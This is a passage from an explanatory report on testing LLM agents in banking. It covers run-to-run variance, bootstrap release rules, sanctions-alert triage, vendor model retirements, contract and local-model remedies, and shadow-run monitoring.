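The unchanged agent first ran seven times on the 18 development questions. It met between 105 and 123 of the 149 criteria in each run, a range of 12 percentage points. From one run to the next, 15 to 28 criteria switched between pass and fail, and the total cost differed by up to 17%. In six of the seven runs, the agent used an Amazon filing for the wrong financial year.

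An automated tool then read the records of these runs and suggested changes to the agent, one at a time. It did this once to lower cost and once to raise accuracy. The tool accepted one change after the agent met seven more criteria, although two runs of the unchanged agent had also differed by seven.

#### The rule they wrote in advance

Galeone and colleagues tested the cheaper version by running it and the original three times each on the nine reserved questions. They ran the two versions back to back, reversing the order in every second round, so that a slow server or a change at the vendor would affect both.

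Before seeing any results, they wrote down how they would judge them:

- *Accuracy:* the change is real only if the 95% interval for the difference in criteria met excludes zero.
- *Cost:* the saving is real only if the whole 95% interval for new cost divided by old cost is below 0.83, the largest fall between two consecutive runs of the unchanged agent.

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap. A computer draws nine questions at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference, keeping each question's old and new results together. It does this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

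| Result on the nine test questions | Version tuned for cost | Version tuned for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost relative to the original | 0.34 (0.22 to 0.58) | 1.08 (0.84 to 1.51) |
| Change in criteria met | −3.7 points (−8.9 to +1.1) | +1.5 points (−5.3 to +7.2) |
| Verdict on cost | Real saving | Within noise |
| Verdict on accuracy | Within noise | Within noise |

Most of the saving came from having a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the long filings. The accuracy version had gained 14 points on the development questions, but its new instructions addressed ambiguities in those questions and helped little with new ones. Without the reserved questions, a firm could easily have released the accuracy version as a major improvement.

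"Within noise" means that the test couldn't establish a difference in the cheaper version's accuracy, but the interval still allows a fall of 8.9 points. A bank might not accept the trade-off on one question about Pfizer's disclosures, where the cost fell from $22.34 to $3.95 but the number of criteria met over three runs also fell, from 33 to 26 out of 39.

A test of one agent on nine questions can't show how other agents would respond to such changes. The comparison for the accuracy version also reused the original agent's earlier runs, so it lacked the protection of interleaved runs. The method is more useful to other firms than the scores are.

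#### Which part needs fixing

Galeone and colleagues also examined 20 failed runs of the original agent. They judged that better instructions would fix 13, better tools would fix 3, and only 4 called for a different model. Waiting for the vendor's next release would therefore be a poor way to fix most of these failures.

Galeone and colleagues classify failures by who could fix them, so the classification depends on what counts as a fix. They asked four other language models to read the same runs and identify where the fault lay, rather than who could fix it. These models usually agreed on what had gone wrong, but 66 of their 80 judgements attributed the failure to the model being tested.

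### A release test for the triage agent

Suppose the vendor announces that it will retire the triage agent's model. The bank could adapt the same approach to decide whether the replacement may close alerts. It writes three conditions before running the new version:

- *Severe failures:* it dismisses none of 299 known true matches.
- *Altered cases:* it handles at least 99% of the 500 altered cases correctly in every run.
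- *Extra work:* the 95% interval for the increase in harmless alerts kept open stays below 3 percentage points. Over a year, 3 points would mean about 1,800 more alerts, or 150 hours of analysts' time.

Suppose the new version meets the first two conditions. To check the third, the bank runs both versions on 2,000 harmless alerts, alternating between them. The new version keeps open 80 alerts that the old one dismisses, and dismisses 60 that the old one keeps open.

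difference = (80 − 60) / 2,000 = 1 percentage point

standard error = √(80 + 60 − 20²/2,000) / 2,000 = 0.59 points

95% interval = 1 ± 1.96 × 0.59 = −0.2 to +2.2 points

The whole interval is below 3 points, so the new version passes. The two versions disagree on 7% of the alerts, but most of that is probably ordinary variation between runs, since two runs of the same version disagreed on 6% in the earlier example.

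With only 200 alerts and the same percentages, the interval would run from −2.7 to +4.7 points. Galeone and colleagues' rule for accuracy would treat this result as noise, which a careless bank might take as permission to release. The new version would fail the bank's rule, because the test hasn't ruled out an unacceptable increase. The accuracy rule suits claims of improvement, but a release test should require evidence that the new version isn't much worse. Otherwise, a bank could pass almost any version by testing it on too few alerts.

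The bank can reuse its 299 true matches for the replacement model as long as nobody has adjusted the agent to them. But it shouldn't keep trying new versions on the same cases until one passes. A version that misses 1% of matches has a 5% chance of catching all 299. If the bank tried ten such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. Galeone and colleagues used their nine reserved questions for two rounds of testing and then retired them.

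### When the vendor controls the model

A bank that rents its model has to finish this test before the provider retires the old version. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model (*Model deprecations*). Galeone and colleagues' agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave notice for that model on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, so requests to it on Anthropic's own platforms now fail.

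OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three months for specialised versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods.

Companies that resell access to a model may retire it earlier than its developer does. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026 as the end date for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic says on its page that neither will retire before the summer of 2027. A bank therefore has to track the retirement dates set by the platform it uses.

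Sixty days' notice of a model's withdrawal is short for the most demanding evidence pack, which would take 650 hours of staff time, or about eight weeks for two people. The bank should have its test cases ready before any notice arrives. It should also switch models well before the old one is withdrawn, so that it can switch back if the new one fails in live use.

Retiring a model also limits later investigations. Anthropic retired the August 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.1 after one year, but brokers must keep some records for six. For most of that period, a broker could study the log but couldn't query the model again. Anthropic has promised to preserve old models' weights and hopes to make the models available again, but has given no date. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for continued access after a model shuts down.

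Vendors can also remove settings or close services. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its newest interface, and requests that include the setting now return an error. OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would close its services for storing prompts and running tests. A bank should therefore keep its prompts, test cases and results in its own systems.

#### What the remedies cost

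| Remedy | What the bank gains | What it gives up | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Updates wait until it has tested them | Early access to improvements | Ends when the vendor retires the version |
| Contract terms | Notice of changes and access to records | Legal costs and perhaps a higher price | Requires bargaining power |
| Local model | Control of the weights and settings | The strongest vendor-hosted models, plus money for hardware and staff | The bank has to run and secure it |
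| Less delegation | Less harm if the agent's behaviour changes | Much of the saved staff time | Reviewers have to pay attention |

Fixing the model version is the easiest remedy and makes sense for almost every use, but it doesn't freeze the vendor's hardware and software. Han found one different decision in 320 runs of a hosted model with a fixed version and a temperature of zero, though one deviation is too few to estimate a rate.

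The OCC encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require vendors to give advance notice of material changes, according to the National Law Review. It also encourages them to consider whether they can see what a vendor's agents do and have the right to test, restrict or stop them. Another National Law Review article notes that some vendors build their products on another company's model, so a bank may depend on a supplier with which it has no contract. The bank should require its vendor to pass on notice of changes at that supplier.

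Small banks may struggle to win such terms. The American Fintech Council (2026) summarises a report that asks regulators to accommodate the practical limits banks face with dominant cloud and AI vendors. Accommodating those limits would not produce the missing evidence. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include proposed guidance on third-party risk, published for comment on 11 September, so expectations may still change.

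Running a model locally gives a bank the most control. Storing the weights is cheap because a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up only about 140 gigabytes. Running the model costs more: at an assumed $2 an hour, one rented graphics processor would cost $17,520 a year, compared with the earlier estimate of $6,000 for the triage agent's ordinary use. A large model may need several processors.

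A local model gives a bank more control, but it can also be less capable. Han ran a local model with three billion parameters on 32 real credit applications. At temperature zero, it produced an identical record in every repeated run, but it approved all 32, including 12 that the earlier scoring model had denied. Much larger local models should do better, but a bank would have to test whether they do well enough.

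Permanently reducing the agent's authority would be expensive, because analysts would spend 5,000 hours a year reviewing every alert. A temporary reduction would cost much less. If the bank limited its agent to recommending outcomes for ten working days while it tested a new version, analysts would review 2,400 alerts in 200 hours, at a cost of $15,000.

### Monitoring between reviews

Before a new version acts, the bank can run it beside the old one, a practice called shadow running. The harness sends each live alert to both versions, but only the old version's decision takes effect. The new version gets read-only tools and can't see the old version's answer. OpenAI similarly advises customers to compare both models on representative requests before switching.

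Ten working days of shadow running would cover 2,400 alerts and cost about $240. If the versions disagreed on 7%, analysts would have 168 alerts to examine, which would take 14 hours. Shadow running uses real alerts in their current proportions, which a prepared test set may not match.

Shadow running misses any true match that both versions dismiss, because there is no disagreement to investigate. It also covers few true matches. Even a bank with 300 a year would expect only about 12 in ten days, so shadow running can't replace the test on 299 known matches.

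After the switch, the bank can watch for unannounced changes by rerunning the same 100 alerts every working night with frozen tool responses. If about six decisions normally differ from the original ones, investigating whenever 13 or more differ should produce about two false alarms a year. A change that raised the disagreement rate to 20% would trigger an investigation on the first night about 97% of the time. These runs would cost $2,500 a year.

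Han's credit model, which approved everyone, shows that agreement alone isn't enough. The bank should also track the share of alerts that receive each decision, the rate of tool errors, and the mix of countries, scripts and missing fields. If dismissals jump from 90% to 97% while the incoming alerts look the same, the bank should investigate even if the agent repeats every answer.

Staff also need to keep checking a random sample of dismissed alerts, and the count has to restart with each new version. At 12 a day, they would check about 250 in the first 21 working days. If they found no missed match, the 95% upper bound on missed matches would be 1.2% of dismissed alerts, compared with 0.1% for the 3,000 they had checked under the old version. The bank knows least about a new version in its first weeks, so it should check more dismissals then and reduce the number later.

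The bank should decide in advance what will make it stop the agent. For example, after one confirmed dismissal of a true match by the triage agent, the bank could send all new alerts to analysts until staff find the cause. According to the National Law Review, the safeguards the OCC suggests include circuit breakers, which halt an agent automatically, and fallback procedures. Analysts should handle some alerts without the agent throughout the year so that they can still do the work if it is stopped.
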